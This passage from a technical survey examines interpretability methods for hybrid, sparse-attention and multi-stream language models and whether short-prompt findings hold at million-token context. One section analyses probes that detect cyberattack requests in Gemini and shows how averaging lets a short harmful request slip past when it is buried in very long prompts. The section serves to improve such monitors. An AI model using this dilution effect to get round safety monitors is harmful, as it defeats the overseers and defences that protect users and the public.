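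In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) provide a partial check using ordinary benchmarks, by removing parts of Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B. In Qwen, removing attention layer 15 or recurrent layer 0 reduced multiple-choice accuracy more than removing any other single layer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* had identified the same layers in its study of dictionary lookup, layer 15 as the first reader and layer 0 as part of the Encode block. The agreement is encouraging because the tasks and methods differ, but the tasks partly overlap, since MMLU questions also require the model to retrieve an answer letter.

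Borobia and colleagues also removed either all the recurrent parts or all the attention parts of a model. In Qwen, perplexity rose about 35,200-fold without the recurrent layers and 82-fold without the attention layers. The 35,200-fold rise is hard to interpret because Qwen has 18 recurrent layers and only six attention layers, and removing 18 layers at random did even more damage. Falcon-H1 allows a fairer comparison because every layer contains both parts. Its perplexity rose 53-fold without the recurrent parts and 3.2-fold without attention, so the recurrent parts evidently do much more than support retrieval.

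The benchmark scores provide little evidence about specialization. Qwen's average score was 0.210 without its attention layers and 0.206 without six random layers. Scores this low mean the model has mostly stopped working in both cases, which would hide any further difference between them.

### From generated lists to real questions

Attention works especially well on lists with one correct value per key, because a single entry in the prompt contains the answer. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used questions about articles, stories and other texts that averaged 84,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 20.2% when information from the text could reach the question only through attention, and to 5.1% when it could do so only through the recurrent state.

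Attention still matters most on these questions, but the recurrent state contributes more than the dictionary tests suggest. With attention alone, the model kept 63% of its accuracy on questions whose answer appears word for word in the text, and 46% on the others. It kept 60% on questions that need one piece of evidence and 50% on those that need several. Neither *Who Asks, Who Answers* nor Kale and colleagues tested answers that a model has to infer from many passages, so the circuits they describe may be only part of how a hybrid uses a long document.

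Training also affects how much a hybrid relies on attention and how much on its recurrent state, even when the layers are identical. Ordinary fine-tuning on question answering raised Qwen's accuracy through attention alone to 25.0% and left its accuracy through the recurrent state at 5.0%. Lee and colleagues then added training passes in which attention couldn't access the earlier text. The model made more use of its recurrent state, and average accuracy rose by another 3.9 percentage points.

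### What carries over from transformers

The lookup part of the transformer account carries over to hybrids. In both architectures, attention heads compare a query at the final token with the keys of earlier tokens and copy information from the best match. This holds across several hybrid families, and a few heads often do most of the retrieval. A researcher looking for these heads in a new hybrid can reasonably start with its softmax layers, especially those in the middle and later parts of the network.

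Hybrid models differ from dense transformers in where the query comes from. In a dense transformer, only attention can bring the relevant key to the final token, so earlier attention layers have to supply it to the reader. In Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, the recurrent layers just before the reader keep the key in their state and turn it into a query. In Nemotron-H, recurrent layers carry forward a key that the model has worked out. The attention heads alone would therefore explain how these models read the answer, but not what determines which answer they read.

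Of the five levels of transfer, the algorithm carries over well, the components match only for the lookup, and the directions carry over only with a fitted translation between the models. The evidence is limited in scale, since the largest model in these two studies, Nemotron-H-47B, has about an eighth of the parameters of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The two largest Qwen models in the dictionary experiments already spread the query over several blocks, so researchers looking for the circuit in the 397-billion-parameter model should transplant groups of blocks together.

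## Sparse attention, shared keys and changed residual streams

A model can use softmax attention in every layer and still differ a good deal from GPT-2. DeepSeek-V4 has no recurrent layers, but its heads share their keys, a separate module selects what they can attend to, and their outputs go into four residual streams. Circuit researchers usually assume that a head has its own keys, can attend to any earlier token, and writes to a single stream.

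### What remains of an attention head

In a standard transformer, each attention head $i$ compares two positions using its own query-key matrix, $W_{Q,i}^\top W_{K,i}$. Developers have changed this mainly to save memory and computation.

| Design | Query-key matrix of head $i$ | What the heads share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $W_{Q,i}^\top W_{K,i}$ | Nothing |
| Sliding window | $W_{Q,i}^\top W_{K,i}$, recent tokens only | Nothing |
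| Grouped-query | $W_{Q,i}^\top W_{K,g(i)}$ | Keys and values within group $g(i)$ |
| Multi-head latent | $W_{Q,i}^\top W_{U,i} W_D$ | One compressed vector per token |
| DeepSeek-V4 | $W_{Q,i}^\top W_{KV}$, applied to merged tokens | One vector that serves as both key and value |

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Singh (2026) notes in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention designs, that the softmax stays exact. Heads in a group can still attend to different tokens and write in different directions, because each has its own $W_Q$ and $W_O$. But overwriting a shared key or value changes every head in the group. Llama-3.1-8B uses this design, with 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values, so part of the existing circuit literature already covers it.

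A sliding window doesn't change the matrix and removes all attention beyond a fixed distance. This doesn't affect a previous-token head, which attends only one position back, but an induction head can't find an earlier occurrence of the current token outside the window. Information can still travel further, one window per layer, so ten layers with 128-token windows reach back about 1,280 tokens. That relay would be a different algorithm from a single lookup, so the layers without a window are the natural place to look for long-range retrieval heads.

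DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses each token into one short vector, from which every head computes its own keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, whereas storing separate keys and values for all 128 heads would take 32,768. Researchers can still calculate a head's query-key matrix from the weights, apart from a small separate part that encodes position. But no head can use a feature that the compression discards, and patching the compressed vector affects all 128 heads.

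In *DeepSeek-V4*, one vector serves as both key and value for every head. In the standard account, one matrix determines where a head attends and another determines what it reads there. Here both depend on $W_{KV}$, so whatever makes an entry match a query is also part of what the head reads, unless the head's output matrix discards it. The sparse layers store one entry per four tokens, but each entry mixes information from eight, because neighboring entries overlap. Corrupting one token therefore changes two entries that also contain information from other tokens. The mixing weights depend on the text, so no fixed matrix connects a query to one earlier token.

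### Do grouped queries concentrate circuits?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that grouped queries make circuits easier to find. The study compares three sizes of Pythia, whose heads have separate keys and values, with three sizes of Qwen2.5, which uses grouped queries. One task is indirect object identification, in which a sentence names two people, says that one of them gave something away, and leaves the model to name the recipient. The others are induction on random tokens and recall of simple facts. Venkatesh removed heads one by one, starting with the most important, until performance on the task had dropped by 80%. The table gives the number of heads this took:

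| Task | Pythia 160M / 1.4B / 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B / 1.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Induction | none found / 22 / 28 | 2 / 6 / 6 |
| Facts known to every model in the family | 135 / 50 / 93 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| All facts the model knew | 135 / 36 / 4 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

Qwen2.5 needs fewer removals throughout, but the size of the difference varies widely. For indirect objects, it needs one head removed, against two to five. For facts, the difference depends on which questions are used. Pythia-6.9B needs 93 removals on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models answered correctly, but only four on the 357 that it answered correctly itself. The paper's text also gives eight removals for Qwen2.5-0.5B on facts, while its table gives one.

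The removals may not be comparable either. Venkatesh describes them as zeroing values, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B six query heads share each set of values. If the six removals in the induction test affected six different sets, they disabled 36 of the model's 336 query heads. The 22 removals in Pythia-1.4B disabled 22 of 384. Qwen's circuit could then be larger than Pythia's when measured in query heads. Removing the output of individual query heads in both families would easily settle this.

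In the two larger Qwen models, the single critical head for both identifying indirect objects and recalling facts is in the first layer. Removing all attention in that layer cut factual accuracy by 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. Venkatesh's controls show that heads in other layers are dispensable, but they don't show whether the first layer contains a circuit for recalling facts or a part that the model needs for almost any text. The first recurrent block in Qwen3.5 raised the same problem.

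Venkatesh concedes that the two families also differ in data, tokenizer and training recipe. Qwen2.5 was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens and Pythia on about 0.3 trillion. The study also gave Qwen factual questions in a question-and-answer format but gave Pythia sentences to complete. The architectures differ in more than their keys, too. Pythia runs the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer in parallel, while Qwen2.5 runs them in sequence, so damage to Qwen's first attention layer immediately corrupts the input to its first feed-forward layer. That alone might create a bottleneck at the start of the network.

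The experiment therefore shows that removing heads affects two model families very differently, but it is only weak evidence that grouped queries are the reason. Testing that explanation requires models that differ only in whether heads share keys. DeepSeek-V4 could provide a further test because all its heads share one set of keys. If sharing concentrates circuits, its circuits should be very concentrated.

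### The selector

DeepSeek-V4's sparse layers choose what to read before the attention heads compute any weights. Their indexer scores each earlier entry $s$ for the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_h w_{t,h}\,\text{ReLU}(q^I_{t,h} \cdot k^I_s)$$

The indexer has several heads of its own, with queries $q^I$, keys $k^I$ and weights $w$. The layer keeps the set $S_t$ of entries with the highest scores, 1,024 of them in V4-Pro. Each attention head then computes its output from those entries and from a window of recent tokens, which is always available. Leaving out the window,

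$$o_{t,i} = \sum_{s \in S_t} A^{(i)}_{t,s}\, c_s$$

where $c_s$ is the stored entry and $A^{(i)}$ is the head's attention table. Suppose an entry matches a head's query better than any other, but the indexer ranks it 1,025th. Its attention weight is zero, exactly as if the head had compared it with the query and found no match. An attention map can't tell these two cases apart. A researcher can, by forcing the entry into $S_t$ and checking whether the head then attends to it.

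All heads in the layer use the same selection, so a change to the indexer can affect all of them. The indexer's queries and the attention queries come from the same compressed vector. A patch to that vector can change both which entries are available and how the heads weigh them. Researchers can separate the two effects by repeating the patch with the original selection held fixed, as they do with expert routing. As in MoE models, gradient-based estimates miss the effect of selecting different entries, because a very small change never brings in an unselected entry.

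Sparse selection drops nothing from a short prompt. With one entry per four tokens, V4-Pro can select every entry in a prompt of up to about 4,096 tokens, and V4-Flash, which selects 512 entries, can do so up to about 2,048 tokens. A real circuit found on a one-sentence prompt could still fail in a long document because the indexer drops an entry the circuit depends on. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with dense attention for its first trillion tokens before introducing the selection. In Pythia, previous-token heads appeared after about two billion tokens, so the basic heads in V4-Flash probably formed before the indexer could influence them.

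Sparse attention can make circuits simpler, but this depends on how the model becomes sparse. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B further, penalizing every link between tokens while keeping prediction loss close to its original level. The models kept only 0.22% and 0.44% of their links. Circuits for specific tasks then needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. These circuits were found in the retrained models, which may not solve the tasks the way the originals did.

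DeepSeek's selection has a different purpose and gives every token the same quota of entries. In the retrained GPT-2, tokens averaged far less than one link per head. A head in V4-Pro that can attend to any of 1,024 entries may still spread its attention too widely to interpret, so the label "sparse" is no reason to expect simple circuits. Neither Draye and colleagues nor Venkatesh tested a model with an indexer.

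### Attention sinks

Attention sinks, such as the first token, absorb the weight that a head has to put somewhere when nothing in the text is relevant. DeepSeek-V4 gives each head a learned alternative, a number $z'$ that appears only in the denominator:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{e^{z_{t,s}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{t,j}} + e^{z'}}$$

If a head attends over two entries that both have a score of 0, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.5. With $z' = 3$, each gets 0.045 and the remaining 91% goes to no entry, so the head can contribute almost nothing.

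Researchers who identify idle heads by their attention to the first token could miss them in this model. Plotting code that rescales each row of the attention map to sum to one would make an idle head look active. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use the same device, so this already matters for some of the MoE models that researchers study.

### Direct contributions with several residual streams

The parallel streams in DeepSeek-V4 are an instance of hyper-connections. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, introduced the version it uses, manifold-constrained hyper-connections. At one token position, let $X_l$ be a table with one row per stream. A layer $F_l$ updates it as follows:

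$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

The weights $A_l$ combine the streams into one input for the layer, $C_l$ determines how much of the layer's output goes to each stream, and the matrix $B_l$ mixes the streams. In mHC, $B_l$ has no negative entries, and every row and column sums to one. This constraint keeps repeated mixing from amplifying the signal. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the largest amplification was nearly 3,000-fold without the constraint and about 1.6-fold with it.

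In a standard transformer, a layer's output stays in the sum unchanged. Here, every later $B$ redistributes it. Writing $m_l$ for the output of layer $l$ and applying the update repeatedly gives

$$X_L = B_{L-1}\cdots B_0\, X_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} B_{L-1}\cdots B_{l+1}\, C_l\, m_l$$

Suppose the model combines the final streams with weights $r$ before the unembedding. For each layer, the product of $r$, the mixing matrices and $C_l$ is a single number, $g_l$. With $v$ again standing for the difference between two answers' unembedding vectors, and $s$ for the final rescaling, direct logit attribution becomes

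$$g_l = r\,B_{L-1}\cdots B_{l+1}\,C_l, \qquad z \cdot v = \frac{1}{s}\Big(r\,B_{L-1}\cdots B_0 X_0 \cdot v + \sum_l g_l\,(m_l \cdot v)\Big)$$

The method still works, but each layer's term needs its own gain, $g_l$. If $r$ gives every stream a weight of one, the mixing cancels out because the columns of each $B$ sum to one, so $g_l$ is the sum of the entries in $C_l$. The cancellation is only approximate in practice, since DeepSeek's procedure for balancing the rows and columns stops after 20 rounds. If $r$ weights the streams unequally, the mixing affects $g_l$.

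Suppose a model has two residual streams, and a layer writes its output to them with weights 1.0 and 0.2. If the next mixing step moves 10% of each stream into the other, the streams then hold 0.92 and 0.28 of the output. A later layer that takes 90% of its input from the first stream and 10% from the second receives 0.86 of the output, but one with these proportions reversed receives only 0.34. An induction head could therefore fail to detect what a previous-token head wrote because it reads mostly from the wrong stream.

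The weights $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ also depend on the token, so researchers have to record them in every run. Removing one layer changes the gains of later layers, but holding the recorded weights fixed isolates a layer's direct contribution. Researchers also have to choose what to apply the logit lens to, because a middle layer no longer has a single partial sum. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) applies it to each stream separately and also disables individual streams to check whether their apparent predictions affect the answer.

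### How small models use four streams

Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that small models may barely use the extra streams. They trained language models with four streams and a variant of mHC that needs less compute. After the early layers, the mixing matrices were often close to the identity, so they barely mixed the streams. One stream supplied most of the input to later layers and received most of their output. When the researchers trained crosscoders across the four streams, most features from layer 4 onward belonged to that stream.

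They also trained versions in which only every sixth mixing matrix could differ from the identity. Perplexity on held-out web text barely changed in the medium model (26.2 to 25.9) and stayed at 24.5 in the large one. On a second web dataset, the large model's perplexity rose from 51.0 to 55.2.

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) got a less one-sided result from a model with 781 million parameters. They set two of its four streams to zero, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. With streams 0 and 2 off, restoring either one repaired 75% to 81% of the damage, so each could largely replace the other. With streams 1 and 3 off, restoring stream 3 repaired 82% and restoring stream 1 repaired 67%. Streams that looked similar by a standard measure were not always interchangeable. The model was too weak for the usual fact-tracing experiments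 because it passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts.

If one stream dominated in DeepSeek-V4, researchers could study it almost as they would a standard residual stream, but these experiments are a poor basis for assuming that one does. Xie and colleagues found that, in unconstrained hyper-connections, mixing accounted for most of the improvement in training loss (0.022 of 0.027), which suggests that mixing can matter more than it did in the small models. Alimaskina and colleagues reduced the dominance of one stream by giving the streams slightly different starting values, so initialization could determine how evenly a model uses its streams. Neither study of trained streams included a DeepSeek-V4 model, although anyone can now download the weights and measure the gains.

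### Attention over earlier layers

Moonshot's Kimi K3 changes the residual stream in another way, with Attention Residuals. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains the motive: a standard residual sum grows with depth, so each layer's share of it shrinks. Attention Residuals instead let every layer choose how much to take from each earlier one. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), layer $l$ receives

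$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\,\delta_i$$

where $\delta_0$ is the token's embedding and the other $\delta_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers. A softmax sets the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ by comparing a learned query for layer $l$ with each earlier output. If the unembedding reads from the layers in the same way, direct logit attribution again needs only a gain for each layer, this time the final weight $\alpha_i$:

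$$z \cdot v = \frac{1}{s} \sum_i \alpha_i\,(\delta_i \cdot v)$$

These weights sum to one, so deleting a layer raises the weights of all the others. An edit elsewhere can also make a layer look more important even if its own output has not changed.

Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory, so models can group layers into blocks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an MoE model that sums the outputs of four attention and four expert layers into one block. Later blocks can scale that sum but not the individual layers within it, so all eight layers have the same gain and their separate terms are still easy to compute.

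Sources disagree about what the original design attends to. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the inputs as running sums instead of separate layer outputs. A layer's output would then be part of every later sum, and its gain would be the total weight on those sums. The paper also reports that weights over running sums become nearly uniform in deep layers because neighboring sums are so similar. Anyone attributing an answer to layers in Kimi K3 should check which version the released code uses.

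The weights over layers can be read directly, as attention maps can, and are just as easy to overinterpret. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) tested this on an ordinary transformer by adding depth routing with a built-in preference for recent layers. The resulting weights reproduced that preference. In a model trained with block Attention Residuals from the start, cutting off groups of sources revealed three localized patterns with causal effects. A large weight on an earlier block may come from a built-in bias, so it is a reason to run an intervention on that block.

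## Whether short-prompt findings hold at very long context

Most circuit research uses very short prompts. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, note that many recent studies leave prompts of more than 100 tokens to future work, while the leading open models accept about a million. A finding from short prompts may not hold at that length because the model may use different components when the relevant text is far away. Even if it uses the same components, a probe or feature trained on short prompts may be inaccurate on their activations. Researchers may also be unable to test the finding because the analysis needs more memory than they have.

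### What a full attention table costs

Each token attends to itself and to every token before it, so a prompt of $n$ tokens has $n(n+1)/2$ query-key pairs per head. The table gives the memory needed to store all the attention weights at two bytes each. The last column is for a model with 1,024 heads, such as Llama-3.1-8B.

| Prompt (tokens) | Pairs per head | Memory per head | Memory for 1,024 heads |
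|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 million | 4 MB | 4 GB |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 10 GB | 10 TB |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 1 TB | 1,000 TB |

Models can still run on very long prompts because they compute attention in blocks and discard the attention weights as they go. Storing the full table of weights would take too much memory, but many analyses don't need it. The attention from a single answer token is one row of the table, which takes 2 MB per head at a million tokens. The residual stream grows only in proportion to prompt length. With 4,096 numbers per token, one layer's activations for a million tokens take about 8 GB, so probes and sparse autoencoders remain practical.

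Activation patching is difficult at very long context because it requires so many runs. Patching every position separately in each of 32 layers takes 64,000 runs on a 2,000-token prompt and 32 million on a million-token prompt, and each run on the longer prompt is also far slower. Researchers would have to patch whole passages at once, which gives less precise results.

### Tracing attention in blocks

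Rosser and colleagues' method, Stream, keeps only the strongest links between blocks of text. For each block of, say, 32 query tokens, it looks for the $k$ best-matching blocks of earlier tokens. It divides the prompt into $k$ stretches, splits each in half, keeps the best $k$ halves, and repeats until each stretch is a single block. It then restricts the model to these links and searches for the smallest $k$ at which the model still produces its original next two tokens. Stream leaves full attention in the first three layers because their attention patterns are much less sparse. With $k = 64$, it would keep two million block links per head for a million-token prompt, instead of 500 billion attention weights.

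Stream removed 97% to 99% of the links in reasoning traces of up to 10,000 tokens, written by a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Rosser and colleagues also ran a needle-in-a-haystack test on Gemma 3 1B, in which the model has to retrieve a fact hidden in a long, unrelated text. Stream removed 90% to 96% of the links in this test and left a visible path from the hidden fact to the answer. Rosser and colleagues present the method as a way to analyze 100,000 tokens or more on consumer hardware, but the longest prompt in these two case studies has 20,000 tokens.

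In exchange for these savings, Stream doesn't show which token within a block mattered, ignores the feed-forward layers and doesn't establish causation. Its search scores each stretch of the prompt using only the first block. At a million tokens with $k = 64$, the first comparison would use 32 tokens to represent about 7,800, so an important sentence elsewhere in the stretch could be dropped before the search reached it. Every query block keeps the same number of earlier blocks, so Stream prunes a larger share of them late in the prompt, where there are more to choose from. At some settings, the model could no longer retrieve facts from near the end of prompts longer than 8,000 tokens.

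Engineers have built similar shortcuts for running models. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) uses a nearest-neighbor search to find the keys that best match a query, which lets a single GPU handle a million tokens. Researchers could use the same search to list each head's strongest links. Keeping a fixed number of links suits heads that focus on a few tokens, but it misrepresents a head that spreads small weights over many tokens. *Twilight* (2025) therefore varies the number it keeps.

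Another option is to retrain the model to use fewer links. Draye and colleagues tried their sparse training on a one-billion-parameter Llama model with an 8,192-token window. The retrained model kept about 0.4% of its links and found the hidden fact in 91.9% of cases, compared with 91.8% for a densely trained version. They describe interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge.

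### Retrieval heads

The best evidence that the same components work at short and long range comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and watched which attention heads copied it into the answer. A head gets credit for a token if its highest attention weight falls on that token in the hidden sentence at the moment when the model outputs the same token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the sentence and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copied, then

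$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model and called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head. In models from four families, 3% to 6% of heads qualified, while 45% to 73% scored zero.

They then masked heads in order of their scores. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Masking the same number of random heads did much less damage. Masking retrieval heads also lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by as much as 23.1% and hurt written step-by-step reasoning. It hardly affected answers given directly from memory.

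Other researchers trained Llama-2-7B further to extend its context from about 4,000 to 80,000 tokens. The heads' retrieval scores in the two versions correlated above 0.8, so the retrieval heads evidently existed before the long-context training. Mixtral's scores correlated equally well with those of Mistral-7B, the dense model it was probably built from. Between model families the correlation was below 0.1, which is unsurprising because heads are numbered arbitrarily.

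But these scores are averages over all prompt lengths, so a head that worked at 2,000 tokens and failed at 50,000 could still pass the threshold. Reporting each head's score by length would be a more direct test.

Newer models also have retrieval heads. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, found that they make up 4% to 9% of heads in four dense models with seven to eight billion parameters, on prompts of up to 8,192 tokens. Masking 87 of them in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) reports a small set of retrieval heads in two versions of the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B. These heads are mostly in later layers and largely the same across documents. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) found that models with fewer, wider heads have about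 as many retrieval heads as models with more, narrower ones, so retrieval heads make up a larger share of their heads.

Which heads are identified as retrieval heads also depends on the detection method. Bayram compared two ways of scoring attention to the hidden fact, and in Qwen2.5-7B the two lists shared only 22% of their combined heads. Scores based on copying also miss heads that retrieve by meaning. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) instead measures how strongly each head's output pushes toward the answer, much as direct logit attribution does, and compares what the head takes from the relevant passage with what it takes from elsewhere. In the test, the text implied the answers but didn't state them in the same words as the expected answers. Disabling the top 50 heads on this measure in Qwen3-8B reduced the overlap between the model's answers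 and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method reduced it to 0.292.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* that the set of retrieval heads is not fixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copy from the hidden sentence at a typical step, but the active heads change from token to token, and 238 of the 1,024 heads are active at least once. Masking the heads active at each step did more damage than masking an equal number from the fixed list. That comparison favors their view by design, because they chose the heads that were attending to the right token at that step.

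Their figures are also more compatible with a fixed set of heads than they suggest. They measured overlap between the active heads and a fixed list as the number of heads in both divided by the number in either. It fell to 0.124 when they extended the list to the top 100 heads. But with only 13 active heads, the overlap can't exceed 0.13, even if all of them are on the list. Nearly all the active heads therefore came from the top 100. A short-prompt survey could find this pool if it included more than the top 20 heads.

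### What distance does to a head

A head that works on a short prompt has to compete with more tokens on a long one. Suppose it gives the correct token a score of 10 and every other token a score of 0. The correct token's attention weight is then

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + n - 1}$$

which is 92% for a prompt of 2,000 tokens and 2% for a million. To keep the same weight, the score has to rise by $\ln 500 \approx 6.2$. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a simplified model shows the same pattern. Attention becomes nearly uniform as prompts grow unless the model multiplies its scores by a factor that grows with $\log n$, and some Qwen models use such a factor. With too large a factor, tokens stop exchanging information.

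Distance also enters the score directly. Most current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of dimensions in the query and key by an angle that depends on position. In a head with $d$ dimensions, pair $i$ contributes

$$r_i \cos\!\left(\varphi_i + \delta\,\theta^{-2i/d}\right)$$

to the score of a token $\delta$ positions back. The lengths and directions of the two vectors set $r_i$ and $\varphi_i$, and $\theta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. In OLMo-2-7B, $\theta$ is 500,000 and $d$ is 128, so the fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 2.6 million. Fast pairs suit a previous-token head, which needs an exact offset. Slow pairs let a head match content at almost any distance.

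Building on an earlier experiment by Chiang and Yogatama, Bayram confirmed that retrieval heads depend on the slow pairs. Zeroing the slowest 32 of 128 dimensions in the retrieval heads cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 98%. The effect had the same direction in all five models tested and grew stronger with longer prompts.

At 8,000 tokens, OLMo-2's slowest-rotating pair of dimensions has rotated by only about one degree, which supports transfer over moderate distances. At a million tokens it would have rotated by 141 degrees, enough to turn a contribution in favor of the right token into one against it. Developers usually raise the rotary base $\theta$ when they extend a model's context, so a head's behavior at 8,000 tokens doesn't determine its behavior at a million.

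The contents of a longer prompt also matter. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studies how models recall which items are paired, such as a person and an object. Earlier work suggested they look up the pair by its position in the list, but the evidence for this weakens as the list grows. The paper proposes two further mechanisms, one of which looks up the pair by the name in the question. A circuit found on a prompt with two or three pairs may therefore describe only part of what the model does with fifty pairs.

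The retrieval tests measure only whether a head attends to a fact requested in the question, so none of this shows that the induction circuit works at long range. Bayram doesn't claim that retrieval heads and induction heads are the same.

### Probes on million-token prompts

Google DeepMind has tested probes at a frontier model's full context length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The attack prompts in the training data had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code, with the harmful request placed before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

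The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average:

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Suppose a probe scores each token in a harmful request 3 and every other token −1, and flags a prompt if the average score is above 0. If 100 tokens of a 200-token prompt are harmful, the average is 1 and the attack is caught. If the same 100 tokens are in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.9996 and the attack is missed, even though the probe still scores those tokens 3.

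Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless 1,000-token prompt triggers a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt does so about 59% of the time.

Both errors appear in Kramár and colleagues' results:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
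|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Same, but highest score at test time | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average within a 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The attention-weighted probe learns which tokens to emphasize, but its weights must sum to one over the whole prompt. The paper says this probe overtriggers on long inputs, although its table shows missed attacks and no false alarms. The windowed probe takes a weighted average over ten tokens at a time and reports the highest one. Text outside the window can't dilute the score, and one stray token affects it less than it would affect a simple maximum.

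Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for automated program search, produced another design that needs only short training prompts. That design missed 4.8% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.7% of the long harmless prompts. The differences between the best designs are within the margin of error.

The windowed probe was trained only on short prompts and caught 97% of the long attacks, so the direction it uses must still carry much the same information near a million tokens in a proprietary MoE model. Part of this success was guaranteed, however, because a token's activation depends only on what comes before it. A request at the very start of a prompt produces the same activations however much code follows. Only the requests placed after the code test the effect of long context, and the published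 table doesn't report them separately. The attacks were also short and explicit. A ten-token window could miss a harmful purpose that emerges only from many scattered passages.

Content can also change what a direction represents. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model may represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. These changes affected information relevant to the conversation, while representations of general knowledge mostly stayed the same. A truthfulness probe could therefore fail in a long conversation even with perfect aggregation.

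### Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

Sparse autoencoders have been tested on much shorter contexts. *Llama Scope* trained its autoencoders on sequences of 1,024 tokens and then applied them to 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55. The error seemed to level off by that point. Some of the increase may come from the different kind of text. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that a feature still responds to the same concept. Checking that would require comparing the passages that activate the feature early and late in a document.

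Results for steering vectors are mixed. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) steered models to put their answers in quotation marks. Ordinary steering worked on prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens but weakened on longer ones. With one method, compliance had dropped by more than half at 16,000 tokens. The paper's own method, which limits how far steering redirects attention, weakened less.

*VERS* (2026), by contrast, found that the effect of steering did not fade. It steered a reasoning model away from expressions of doubt and removed 99% to 100% of them at every point up to the fiftieth paragraph of an answer. But *VERS* tests a long answer instead of a long prompt, and it adds the steering vector again at about 36 paragraph breaks. This repetition may be why the effect lasts.

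*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that steering vectors grow in magnitude as the prompts used to compute them include more examples, with the largest increase after the first example. A steering strength chosen for vectors from short prompts may therefore be wrong for vectors from longer ones.

### Tested and advertised lengths

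| Finding | Longest prompt tested (tokens) | Share of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Probes in Gemini 2.5 Flash (Kramár and colleagues) | 1,040,000 | About 100% |
| Retrieval heads (Wu and colleagues) | 50,000 | 5% |
| Block-level attention tracing (Rosser and colleagues) | 20,000 | 2% |
| Steering the format of answers (*Don't Lose Focus*) | 16,000 | 1.6% |
| Retrieval heads and RoPE (Bayram) | 8,192 | 0.8% |
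| Sparse autoencoders (*Llama Scope*) | 8,192 | 0.8% |

Even the older models accept much longer texts than the autoencoder test used. Llama-3.1-8B has a window of about 128,000 tokens, 16 times the longest text in that test, and one of the Yi models in Wu and colleagues' study accepts 200,000. *Twilight* mentions models with windows of up to ten million tokens.

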